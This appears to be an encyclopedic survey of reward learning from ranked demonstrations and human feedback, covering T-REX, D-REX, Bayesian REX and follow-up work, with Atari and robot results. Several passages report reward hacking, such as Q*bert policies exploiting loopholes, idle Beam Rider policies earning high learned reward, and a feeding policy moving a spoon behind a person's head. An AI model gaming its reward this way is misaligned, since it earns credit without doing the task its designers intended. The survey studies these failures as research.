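# Learning rewards from ranked demonstrations and from many kinds of human feedback, 2019 to 2020

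## Why imitation stopped at the level of the demonstrator

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a program infers what a person wants from what the person does. The person may demonstrate the task, choose between two attempts at it, or push a robot's arm away from a glass. Researchers took up the problem because few goals can be written as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is not clear how to write the reward for these tasks as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone.

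Three papers from 2019 and 2020 changed how the field learned rewards from people. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a goal from mediocre demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. Later that year Brown, Goo and Niekum published D-REX, which produces the ranking automatically. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave one formula for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, pressing an off switch and several other kinds of behaviour. The difficulties these papers addressed are easiest to see in a beginner playing a video game.

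### A novice at Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The state is what the screen currently shows, and the actions are the joystick moves. A policy is the rule a player, human or program, uses to pick the next action. A trajectory is a recording of one game, screen by screen, with or without the joystick moves. A novice's trajectory is also a demonstration, because the novice was attempting the task. A reward function gives each state a number, here the points gained at that moment, and a trajectory's return is the sum of these numbers. If every brick is worth one point and the novice breaks twelve before losing the last ball, the return is 12. Strong players do far better by opening a channel at one edge of the wall and sending the ball through it to bounce around behind the wall and clear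 bricks from above, which the novice has never done.

Given a reward function, a program can improve by reinforcement learning: it plays, observes the rewards, and adjusts its policy to raise the return. Breakout already has a score, so learning it from a novice is an artificial case. Researchers like this case because they can hide the score from the program, let it learn only from the novice's play, and then use the score as the true reward to evaluate the result.

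### Copying the play, or inferring the goal

Behavioural cloning uses no rewards. A programmer takes the recordings, including the joystick moves, and trains a network to predict the novice's move on each screen. The method takes little compute, but small errors compound. A clone that moves the paddle slightly late meets the ball in positions that never came up in the recordings. It has no example to follow there, so it errs again and drifts further off. For this reason, Ho and Ermon (2016) observe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. More data reduces the drift, but even a perfect clone misses the balls that the novice missed and never opens the channel, so it too averages 12. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that with this kind of imitation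 it is "impossible to significantly exceed human performance".

Inverse reinforcement learning looks more promising because it tries to infer the novice's goal, which may be a better guide than the novice's performance. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible, and the policy need not repeat the novice's moves.

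Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms search for a reward function that makes the demonstrations near-optimal. Suppose the demonstrator is a novice at Breakout. If the function rewards each broken brick, the novice's games score far below what is possible. The same games look excellent under a function that rewards keeping the paddle near the middle of the screen, where the novice happened to keep it. The search therefore favours this second, wrong function, and a policy that maximises it will play like the novice. Some versions allow for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, but according to Brown and colleagues, even these look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, which ties the result to the demonstrator's own performance.

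Ho and Ermon studied a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, allowing the reward to be any function and putting no penalty on complicated ones. They proved that reinforcement learning on the inferred reward then yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), which records how often a policy reaches state s and takes action a there, with later visits counting for less. A policy's expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, so the two policies have the same expected return under every reward function, including the true one. In practice the recordings are finite, researchers do penalise complicated rewards, and the match is only approximate, but the demonstrator's behaviour remains the target.

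Ho and Ermon used this result to develop generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which one network learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL does not recover a reward function. Brown (2020) writes in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL cannot do significantly better than the demonstrator because it explicitly matches the demonstrator's states and actions.

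Even a flawless demonstrator's recordings fit many reward functions equally well, a further difficulty known as reward ambiguity. The extreme case is a reward function that is zero in every state. Every policy then earns 0, so every policy is optimal, including a novice's, a champion's and doing nothing. This function fits any set of recordings and carries no information about the task. Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and proposed choosing, among the functions that fit, one under which the observed policy outscores other policies by as much as possible. That is a sensible way to choose when the demonstrator is an expert, but it does harm when the demonstrator is a novice, because the other policies include all the better ones.

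Reward ambiguity is still a problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that anyone acted optimally, but still needs extra measures against rewards that are the same everywhere.

### Learning from comparisons

A single comparison is enough to rule out the all-zero reward, which fits any demonstration. If a person watches two of the novice's games, A and B, and prefers A, the all-zero reward doesn't fit that preference because it gives both games a return of 0. Brown and colleagues make this point about ranked demonstrations.

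People do misjudge, however, and two games may be nearly equal, so a program that learns from comparisons needs a rule that connects returns with choices and leaves room for error. The usual rule goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(return A) / (exp(return A) + exp(return B))

Say that A has a return of 3 and B a return of 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, and the probability that the person prefers A is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. The person picks the better game roughly three times in four. Only the difference between the returns matters: 103 and 102 also give 0.73, while equal returns give 0.5 and a difference of 5 gives 0.99. Christiano and colleagues liken the rule to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is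 to beat the other. (Jeon and colleagues' formula extends it to any number of options.)

During learning, the program has the person's choices but not the returns, so it adjusts its reward function until the probabilities the rule gives match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought this procedure to deep reinforcement learning, where both the policy and the reward function are neural networks. Three processes ran side by side:

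- The policy played, and trained on the current estimate of the reward.
- The system cut pairs of clips from this play, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who marked one as better, called a tie, or declined to compare them.
- The reward network trained on all the choices collected so far.

The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. Without this assumption, the predicted chance of an error falls almost to zero when one clip is much better than the other, but people still make mistakes in those cases.

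With 700 comparisons from a human rater, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. The Atari results were more mixed. Human raters made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and in parallel experiments a program made the comparisons instead, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. With 3,300 of the program's labels, the method matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, but no number of these labels was enough in Breakout. The method also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no score existed, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

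Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, because the policy reached situations that the early clips had not covered and the reward network had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley repeated at length. They concluded that people should give feedback throughout training. T-REX departs from that advice by collecting its rankings once, before reinforcement learning begins.

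Ibarz and colleagues, from the same two companies, added demonstrations. They first trained the policy to imitate an expert game tester, so that it would reach parts of the game worth comparing, and then gathered up to 6,800 comparisons per game during training, mostly from a simulated judge. The demonstrations helped most in games that required exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone had led to no progress. In seven of nine games, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation, but the method surpassed the human demonstrator only in Pong and Enduro. Enduro is weak evidence of extrapolation because the expert played it rather badly and every version of the program did better.

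Demonstrations can limit even a method meant to surpass the demonstrator. In one variant, Ibarz and colleagues generated extra labels without more human labelling by pairing clips of the expert's play with clips of the program's early play and automatically marking the expert's as better. This helped in the games that were hard to explore. It hurt in Breakout because the expert's games did not include the channel behind the wall, so the labels trained the reward network to favour play without it. The team also froze reward networks from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In three of the nine games, the policy found loopholes, and its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed.

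Comparison-based training later played a much larger role in language models. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it enabled the success of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### What was missing in early 2019

No method could yet learn from poor demonstrations of a complex task and clearly outperform them without either access to the true reward or a person (real or simulated) answering questions throughout training. Programs that started from demonstrations and then trained on the true reward could improve on the demonstrator, although often not by much. Syed and Schapire had proved in 2008 that a program can be guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if it is told in advance which features are good and which are bad. But someone had to design those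 features by hand, and the program had to solve the whole task repeatedly as it learned. Other methods coped with bad demonstrations only if most of the other demonstrations came from experts, or if someone had sorted the failures into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short.

On Atari, inverse reinforcement learning had not even reached the demonstrator's level. Brown and colleagues cite 2018 tests by Tucker and others in which the leading methods failed on these games despite near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Trying to beat a bad Breakout player with T-REX, using recordings and a ranking, was therefore ambitious.

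The other gap was theoretical. Each kind of human feedback had its own methods, with their own assumptions about what the person was doing. Inverse reinforcement learning treated a demonstration as the best, or nearly the best, of everything the person could have done. Work on comparisons used the two-option rule or one of several other losses. Ibarz and colleagues had used demonstrations and comparisons together, but they did so by joining two training procedures, a cloning loss for the policy and the choice rule for the reward network. They connected the two with improvised automatic labels.

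Researchers often had no account of what a robot should conclude from less deliberate signals. Jeon and colleagues note that when a person pushed a robot's arm onto a different path, most existing methods changed the current motion but not the robot's estimate of the reward, so the robot could make the same mistake the next time. They also found that earlier work had not specified how a robot might learn a reward from someone pressing its off switch.

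## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, needs a handful of recorded attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. It does not need the demonstrator's actions, so the recordings can be videos of the screen. Brown and colleagues looked for a reward function that explains why some attempts rank above others, rather than one that makes every attempt look good. If a novice at Breakout breaks three bricks in one game, seven in another and twelve in a third, the ranking shows what counts as improvement. A reward function that captures this may also correctly score a game with two hundred broken bricks, although the method does not guarantee it.

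### The procedure

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations. A ranking of 12 settles 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs.
2. The program picks a pair at random and cuts a clip from each recording, both of the same length.
3. A neural network gives each screen in the clips a predicted reward, and the program adds these up to get a predicted return for each clip.
4. The program computes the pairwise ranking loss, adjusts the network to reduce it, and goes back to step 2.
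5. When the reward network has finished training, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the learned reward.

The program does not play the game until step 5.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry rule gives to the ranking's answer:

loss = −log [ exp(return of better clip) / (exp(return of better clip) + exp(return of worse clip)) ]

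Suppose the network predicts returns of 3 and 2 for two clips. If the clip with 3 comes from the higher-ranked game, the rule gives the ranking a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it comes from the lower-ranked game, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Equal returns, which the all-zero reward gives to every pair, produce a loss of 0.69. Training concentrates on mistakes, because a pair that the network already orders correctly by a margin of 5 has a loss below 0.01 and barely changes the network.

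Sixty-six examples are too few to train a network that reads images, so Brown and colleagues cut 6,000 pairs of clips from the demonstrations for most Atari games, each clip 50 to 100 observations long. This makes the labels noisier, because each label describes the whole game, and a clip from a strong game may show the player losing a ball.

On Atari, the better game's clip also had to start no earlier than the worse game's clip. Without this rule, the network would sometimes learn that the opening of a good game beats the late stages of a bad one, even though more bricks are gone by then. The rule favours rewards that rise as a game goes on, which helps when players make progress over time. In the racing game Enduro, policies trained on short clips scored no points, so the researchers used 2,000 pairs of whole games instead, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

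They also masked the score and the number of lives, since a network that receives the score as input may learn just to read it. In some games they hid other indicators too, such as the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider and the oxygen meter in Seaquest. For simulated robots, they trained five reward networks on different random pairs and averaged the outputs to reduce overfitting.

Clips of equal length leave one thing undetermined. Adding the same constant to the reward of every screen raises both returns equally, so the loss stays the same. But whole games differ in length, and during policy training that constant decides whether staying alive pays. On Atari, the researchers passed the predicted reward through a sigmoid, a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so every extra moment of play earned something. (The D-REX paper later included a control that rewarded survival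 alone.)

### Results on games and simulated robots

To make the Atari demonstrations, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score, saved copies of it at intervals, and recorded 12 games per title from these partly trained copies. They ranked the games by true score, so the main experiment tested T-REX with a perfect ranking. The table gives the results of that experiment and of a second one in which paid workers judged the same games.

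| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' labels | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
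| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. A version of behavioural cloning that works from video did worse than the average demonstration in every game. GAIL beat the average demonstration only in Space Invaders, even though it had the joystick moves and ten playthroughs from the agent that produced the best demonstration.

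These figures are higher than a typical run would reach, because each comes from the best of three training runs and reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained a five-network version of T-REX on the same kind of demonstrations. It scored higher in Beam Rider, at 5,925, but reached only 282 in Enduro and 0 in Seaquest.

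The robot experiments used three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible, with demonstrations grouped into stages from very poor to fair. The two-legged HalfCheetah travelled 12.5 units in its best stage 1 demonstration and 46.9 with T-REX. The one-legged Hopper travelled 3.7 units in its best stage 1 demonstration and 15.1 with T-REX, close to the 15.9 reached by an agent trained on the true reward. T-REX did badly on the four-legged Ant, which travelled only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 in its best stage 2 demonstration and 26.6 with cloning.

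HalfCheetah also shows the limits of the extrapolation. The stage 1 demonstrator crawled, and T-REX learned only a faster crawl. T-REX learned a gait that covered a distance of 143.4 only when given stage 3 demonstrations, which already covered 89.9. Training on the true reward reached 199.1.

Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons with the 3,400 that Ibarz and colleagues used. T-REX did use fewer comparisons, but each covered two whole games, while each of the 3,400 covered two short clips. The demonstrations used by Ibarz and colleagues also scored 38 times higher on average. In Seaquest, their expert scored 101,120 points, so their final score of 500 was a failure, whereas T-REX's 747 counted as a success because its best demonstration scored 600. T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games that both teams tested and lower in the other four.

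### Weaker rankings

Anyone who has the true scores to rank demonstrations perfectly has little need to learn a reward, so Brown and colleagues degraded the ranking in several ways.

When neighbouring demonstrations in Hopper were swapped at random, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. With nine demonstrations, that is about five of the 36 pairs. Swapping neighbours mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality, so the test gives little evidence of what would happen if the person ranking them misunderstood the task.

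The labels in the table's right-hand columns came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair received six labels, and the researchers kept the majority answer, dropping ties and pairs where most people were unsure. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Its performance collapsed on Enduro, where the labels were 58.6% accurate, not far above chance. But on Beam Rider, with 63.0% accuracy, it did slightly better than with the true ranking, and it failed on Pong with 79.6% accuracy. Label accuracy alone evidently doesn't explain the results. Which pairs people get wrong probably matters too, and some of the differences may just be variation between runs.

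Human play was harder to learn from in some games. Trained on recordings of novices, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human score in three of five games: Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and also did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman. Brown and colleagues point out that these two games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives. *SPLASH!* (2025), on learning long tasks from poor demonstrations, adds that different sections of a long task are hard to compare, which is another likely reason.

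In the last test, the researchers replaced the true ranking with the order in which the learning agent had produced the robot recordings, assuming that later attempts are better. HalfCheetah reached 51.4, 54.9 and 154.7 in its three stages, about the same as with the true ranking. Hopper fell from 15.8 to 11.2 in stage 3, and Ant stayed poor. Sorting by time works only if the demonstrator keeps improving, as an agent training on the true reward usually does.

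### Detecting a bad reward

On a benchmark, a researcher can plot the learned return of many trajectories against their true return, including trajectories far better than any demonstration. If learned return keeps rising with true return beyond the demonstrator's range, the reward has extrapolated. Brown and colleagues found this pattern in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

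The correlation was weaker in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert. The Pong reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss, so the policy scored −2, which is better than the demonstrator's −6 but still a defeat. In Q\*bert, the policy scored very high by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations showed this trick, so the high score is poor evidence that the reward captured the game.

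These plots require the true return, which nobody has in a real application. Brown, Coleman and colleagues offered a check that does without it, called Bayesian REX. T-REX settles on one reward function, although many others fit the ranking about as well. Bayesian REX draws a large sample of them, as follows:

- A network learns to summarise each screen as 64 numbers. It trains on the ranking and on side tasks such as predicting the next screen. The program then freezes it.
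- A reward function is now just a set of 64 weights on those numbers. The program samples weights, favouring those that explain the ranking well. With 66 comparisons, 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.
- The program computes a policy's return under every sampled function and reports the average and the 5th percentile, a pessimistic estimate that only one function in twenty falls below.

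Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. The spread of predicted returns can also help reveal reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing the task. In Beam Rider, a policy that never touches the controls survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. Its true score is 0, but its average predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for a policy that scored 2,587. At the 5th percentile, the idle policy's predicted return was far lower than the other policy's, at −1,557 against 31.5.

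The check failed in Seaquest. The idle policy had a 5th percentile of 842.5, while no real policy exceeded 26. Adding one idle game at the bottom of the ranking lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile to −578. The opposite error occurred in Breakout. A policy with a true score of 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, worse than the idle policy's 1.0, because it broke layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached. Adding one ranked game from each policy put the two in the right order.

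So a pessimistic estimate can reject the extrapolation that T-REX is designed to make, and from the rankings alone, an excellent policy and a cheating one may look equally strange. In these two games, one or two extra judgements were enough to tell which kind of policy it was, but someone had to make them after seeing what the policy did.

Game length also distorted the learned rewards' predictions for human play. One of the researchers recorded several styles of play in Space Invaders. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored 0 points but had a higher predicted return than shooting at two columns of aliens, which scored 315, because the hiding player survived longer. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring styles had the highest predicted returns.

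### Causal confusion

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward network may be unsound even if it predicts comparisons it has not seen. They generated 324 trajectories by adding varying amounts of randomness to an expert policy's actions, then labelled all 52,326 pairs by true reward. They used the same ranking loss as T-REX. The tasks were moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

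| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the learned reward, not in reinforcement learning. The networks had learned to reward features that were only correlated with success in the data, an error known as causal confusion. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the network rewarded a smaller signed distance to the mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the resulting policy moved the spoon behind the person's head. In Reacher, fast joints were slightly more common in high-reward states, and the arm learned to spin.

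Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal in Reacher. But in a separate feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward network's inputs left out the food's location. T-REX's masking carries a similar risk in Seaquest, where the oxygen meter matters to a player.

Tien and colleagues also found that the learned reward in HalfCheetah roughly agreed with the true one once it was trained on 7,140 comparisons. They attributed this to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly as an input. T-REX's success on this robot is therefore less impressive than it first appears.

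More feedback does not always help, although the Bayesian REX results are encouraging. Tien and colleagues added comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds, and the policy stayed poor even though accuracy stayed high. Adding a penalty for straying from the training data made the results worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives a small one-step problem in which every reward that minimizes the T-REX loss leads to a badly suboptimal choice. The example proves that fitting the ranking well does not guarantee a good choice, but it does not show how often such data would arise in practice.

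### Work that builds on the ranking idea

One response is to keep the policy close to the recordings. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) used T-REX's loss to add rewards to a fixed collection of recorded play, then trained a policy on that collection alone with a method that penalises departures from the recorded actions. Across 13 datasets, its normalised scores added up to 1,052, compared with 1,026 for the true reward and 616 for behavioural cloning. This total favours TROFI because, for each of the 12 robot datasets, it includes the best result from four trials that ranked different shares of the recordings. With only 5% of the recordings ranked for every robot dataset, the robot scores added up to 963, still close to the 992 for the true reward, though the rankings again came from true returns.

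A policy trained on T-REX's fixed reward can reach states that the demonstrations never covered, so *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) keeps updating its scoring model on new data during reinforcement learning.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combined comparisons between whole attempts with frame-by-frame estimates of progress, using over a million video recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The comparisons let them use failed attempts, for which progress is hard to define. They generated the comparisons automatically, for instance by playing part of a successful attempt backwards and marking it as worse. They also reduced every video to eight frames so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality.

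Rankings can also come from ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked people to grade one attempt at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. Their method, Ranked Return Regression or R4, takes one attempt from each grade and ranks them by the returns its reward network predicts. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and grade. If three attempts have grades 1, 2 and 0 and the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation of ranking so that small changes in the predicted returns can guide training.

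Kharyal and colleagues proved that the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that put the grades in the right order, provided that the grades contain no errors and the network can represent the true reward. A causally confused reward can also agree with the grades, so the guarantee does not rule it out. In simulation, R4 reached higher final returns than an earlier rating method and three comparison methods in four of six robot tasks. Eight people then graded 100 clips for one or both of two further tasks, using 4 to 12 grades. R4 outperformed the earlier rating method on both tasks, and the participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

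## Producing the rankings without a human

T-REX needs a person to rank the demonstrations first. Many collections of recordings come without a ranking, and attempts of similar quality are hard to rank. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) replaced the person with the assumption that a program imitating the demonstrator does worse the more often it acts at random. The method is called D-REX, short for disturbance-based reward extrapolation.

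### The procedure

1. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. This step needs the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX does not.
2. The clone attempts the task at several noise levels. At level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its own choice otherwise.
3. The program ranks the new trajectories by noise, with the least noisy at the top. Trajectories from the same level tie.
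4. A reward network trains on this ranking with T-REX's pairwise ranking loss.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy on the learned reward.

On Atari, Brown and colleagues trained a clone on ten demonstrations and ran it 20 times at each of five noise levels (2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). Five levels make ten pairs, so the 100 trajectories give 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 ranked pairs, compared with 66 from T-REX's twelve demonstrations. The lowest level is above zero because a clone with no randomness often gets stuck. In Breakout, it may lose a ball and never press the button that launches the next one. For the simulated robots, the researchers trained the clone on a single demonstration of 1,000 steps and used 20 noise levels. They dropped pairs of the clone's trajectories whose noise levels differed by less than 30 percentage points, which made training more stable.

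In Breakout, a clone with little noise clears some bricks and a random player clears very few. Cleared bricks become more common as the noise falls, so the network learns to reward them. Features that appear equally often at every noise level get no weight. As with T-REX, this reward is meant to extrapolate beyond the novice's play. The risk is that noise also changes other features. Jerky paddle movements, for example, become rarer as the noise falls, and the ranking alone cannot show whether they matter.

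### Noise, mistakes and return

Suppose the clone's own choice is the best action with probability q at every step. At noise level ε, it makes its own choice with probability 1 − ε, so it acts optimally with probability q(1 − ε). Over T steps, the expected number of suboptimal actions is

T(1 − q(1 − ε))

With T = 1,000 and q = 0.8, this gives 200 suboptimal actions without noise, 600 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. The formula assumes that each state has a single best action, that q is the same everywhere, that the states are independent, and that there are so many actions that a random one is almost never right. With only four actions, a random choice is right a quarter of the time, and the counts still rise with the noise, from 200 to 475 to 750.

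But the formula counts actions, and return depends on which actions go wrong. One late paddle movement can lose a ball, while fifty pointless ones may have no effect on return. Brown and colleagues say they prove that return falls with high probability as noise increases, but their appendix proves only that the number of mistakes rises, along with an upper limit on the loss those mistakes can cause.

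The evidence that return falls steadily as noise increases is therefore empirical. The researchers plotted the clone's return at each noise level in two robot tasks and seven Atari games. On average, it fell almost steadily from about the demonstrator's level to that of random play. Each point is an average of 20 trajectories for the Atari games but only five for the robot tasks.

### What the theory guarantees

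Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learned policy is certain to beat its demonstrator. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. The condition is

best possible return − demonstrator's return > feature mismatch + 2 × error / (1 − γ)

The error is the largest gap between the learned and true reward in any state. The feature mismatch is the largest difference, for any single feature, between the total amounts the learned policy and the optimal policy collect over time.

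With γ = 0.99, the discount weights add up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so an error of 0.01 per state can change a return by at most 1. The error can raise one policy's return and lower the other's, so the last term is 2. If the best possible return is 50 and the demonstrator gets 40, the guarantee holds as long as the feature mismatch is below 8. With an error of 0.1, the last term becomes 20, which is more than the difference of 10 between the two returns, so the guarantee no longer holds.

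The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor, provided the learned reward is still accurate. However, nobody can check it without knowing the true reward. It also doesn't involve rankings or noise, so it shows what an accurate reward would achieve but not whether D-REX will find one.

If rewards are weighted sums of features, a full ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity about the reward than knowing only the optimal policy. Each reward function is a point in a space of weights. Learning that policy A is at least as good as policy B cuts this space in two and removes the points on one side. Knowing the optimal policy provides one cut for every other policy. A full ranking provides the same cuts, plus those between the policies that are not optimal, and extra cuts can only remove points.

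The extra cuts matter when circumstances change. Suppose an expert always picks the first of three actions. A reward of 1 for its outcome and 0 for the other two explains this perfectly, even if the second outcome is dull and the third is a disaster. If the first action stops working, this reward gives a program no basis for choosing the dull outcome over the disaster.

The other result says how fast comparisons reduce ambiguity. In an idealised case, each one removes half of the wrong reward functions that remain, so k comparisons leave a fraction 1/2ᵏ. Removing 99% takes log₂(100) = 6.6 comparisons, or seven in practice. This case assumes that:

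- the true reward is a weighted sum of known features;
- the comparisons are all correct, and come at random from all possible pairs of trajectories;
- the wrong reward functions are spread evenly over the comparisons that would remove them.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such sampling is infeasible in practice and offer noise instead. But D-REX's comparisons all come from one cloned policy, so many of them probably rule out the same reward functions. Tien and colleagues also drew their comparisons from one noisy policy, and they still learned bad rewards from tens of thousands of correct comparisons.

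### Results and the survival bonus

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The table shows results for the seven Atari games. Its last column is a control that gives a reward of +1 for every step the player survives.

| Game | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
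| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

In the robot tasks, the return on HalfCheetah rose from 188 in the demonstration to 973, a gain of 418%, even though the clone averaged −116. On Hopper, the return reached 2,072, which is 77% above the best demonstration, but with a standard deviation of 1,574. GAIL did better on Hopper, at 2,700, although it is designed only to match the demonstrator.

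As with T-REX, each figure comes from the best of three training runs. The Q\*bert score is again poor evidence of extrapolation, because the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. D-REX's worst score in Pong was −21, the lowest possible. In the other six games, its worst score was better than the demonstrator's worst.

Performance may suffer without a real ranking. T-REX, which used a true ranking of weaker demonstrations, scored more than twice as much as D-REX in Breakout and Enduro, but less than half as much in Beam Rider. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different demonstrations.

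On Atari, D-REX uses T-REX's sigmoid, which makes the reward positive at every step. Longer games usually score higher, so this bonus for staying alive might explain the results without any learning from the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues ran the survival control to test this. The control beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. D-REX scored higher than the control in these games, but exceeding the demonstrator there is weak evidence that it had inferred a goal.

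Enduro and Seaquest are more informative. A player can keep either game going indefinitely by doing nothing, so the control learned to idle and scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest. D-REX learned to play both. It also beat the best demonstration in Space Invaders, while the control did not.

### The "do nothing" recordings

The comparison on Enduro and Seaquest was not quite even, because D-REX was given examples of idling that the control did not have. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues added four 500-step recordings in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below everything else. Without these recordings, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and the policy sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it. The paper gives no separate scores for D-REX without the recordings, so it is hard to know how much they contributed to its lead in those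 two games.

They also weaken the claim that D-REX needs no supervision or side information. The researchers concede that the recordings encode some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing may be the best policy where acting is very risky. Deciding that idling is bad takes little effort, and for most games the decision is obviously right, but a person made it after seeing what went wrong. The researchers also masked parts of the screen by hand, as they had for T-REX, so D-REX still relied on people who knew the games, even though nobody had to rank demonstrations.

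### When noise is a poor guide to quality

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, accepted that noise lowers return but objected that D-REX ignores how much. They added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks. As noise increased, return typically followed an S-shaped curve, dropping steeply at a noise level that depended on the task. A fitted sigmoid explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship they attribute to D-REX.

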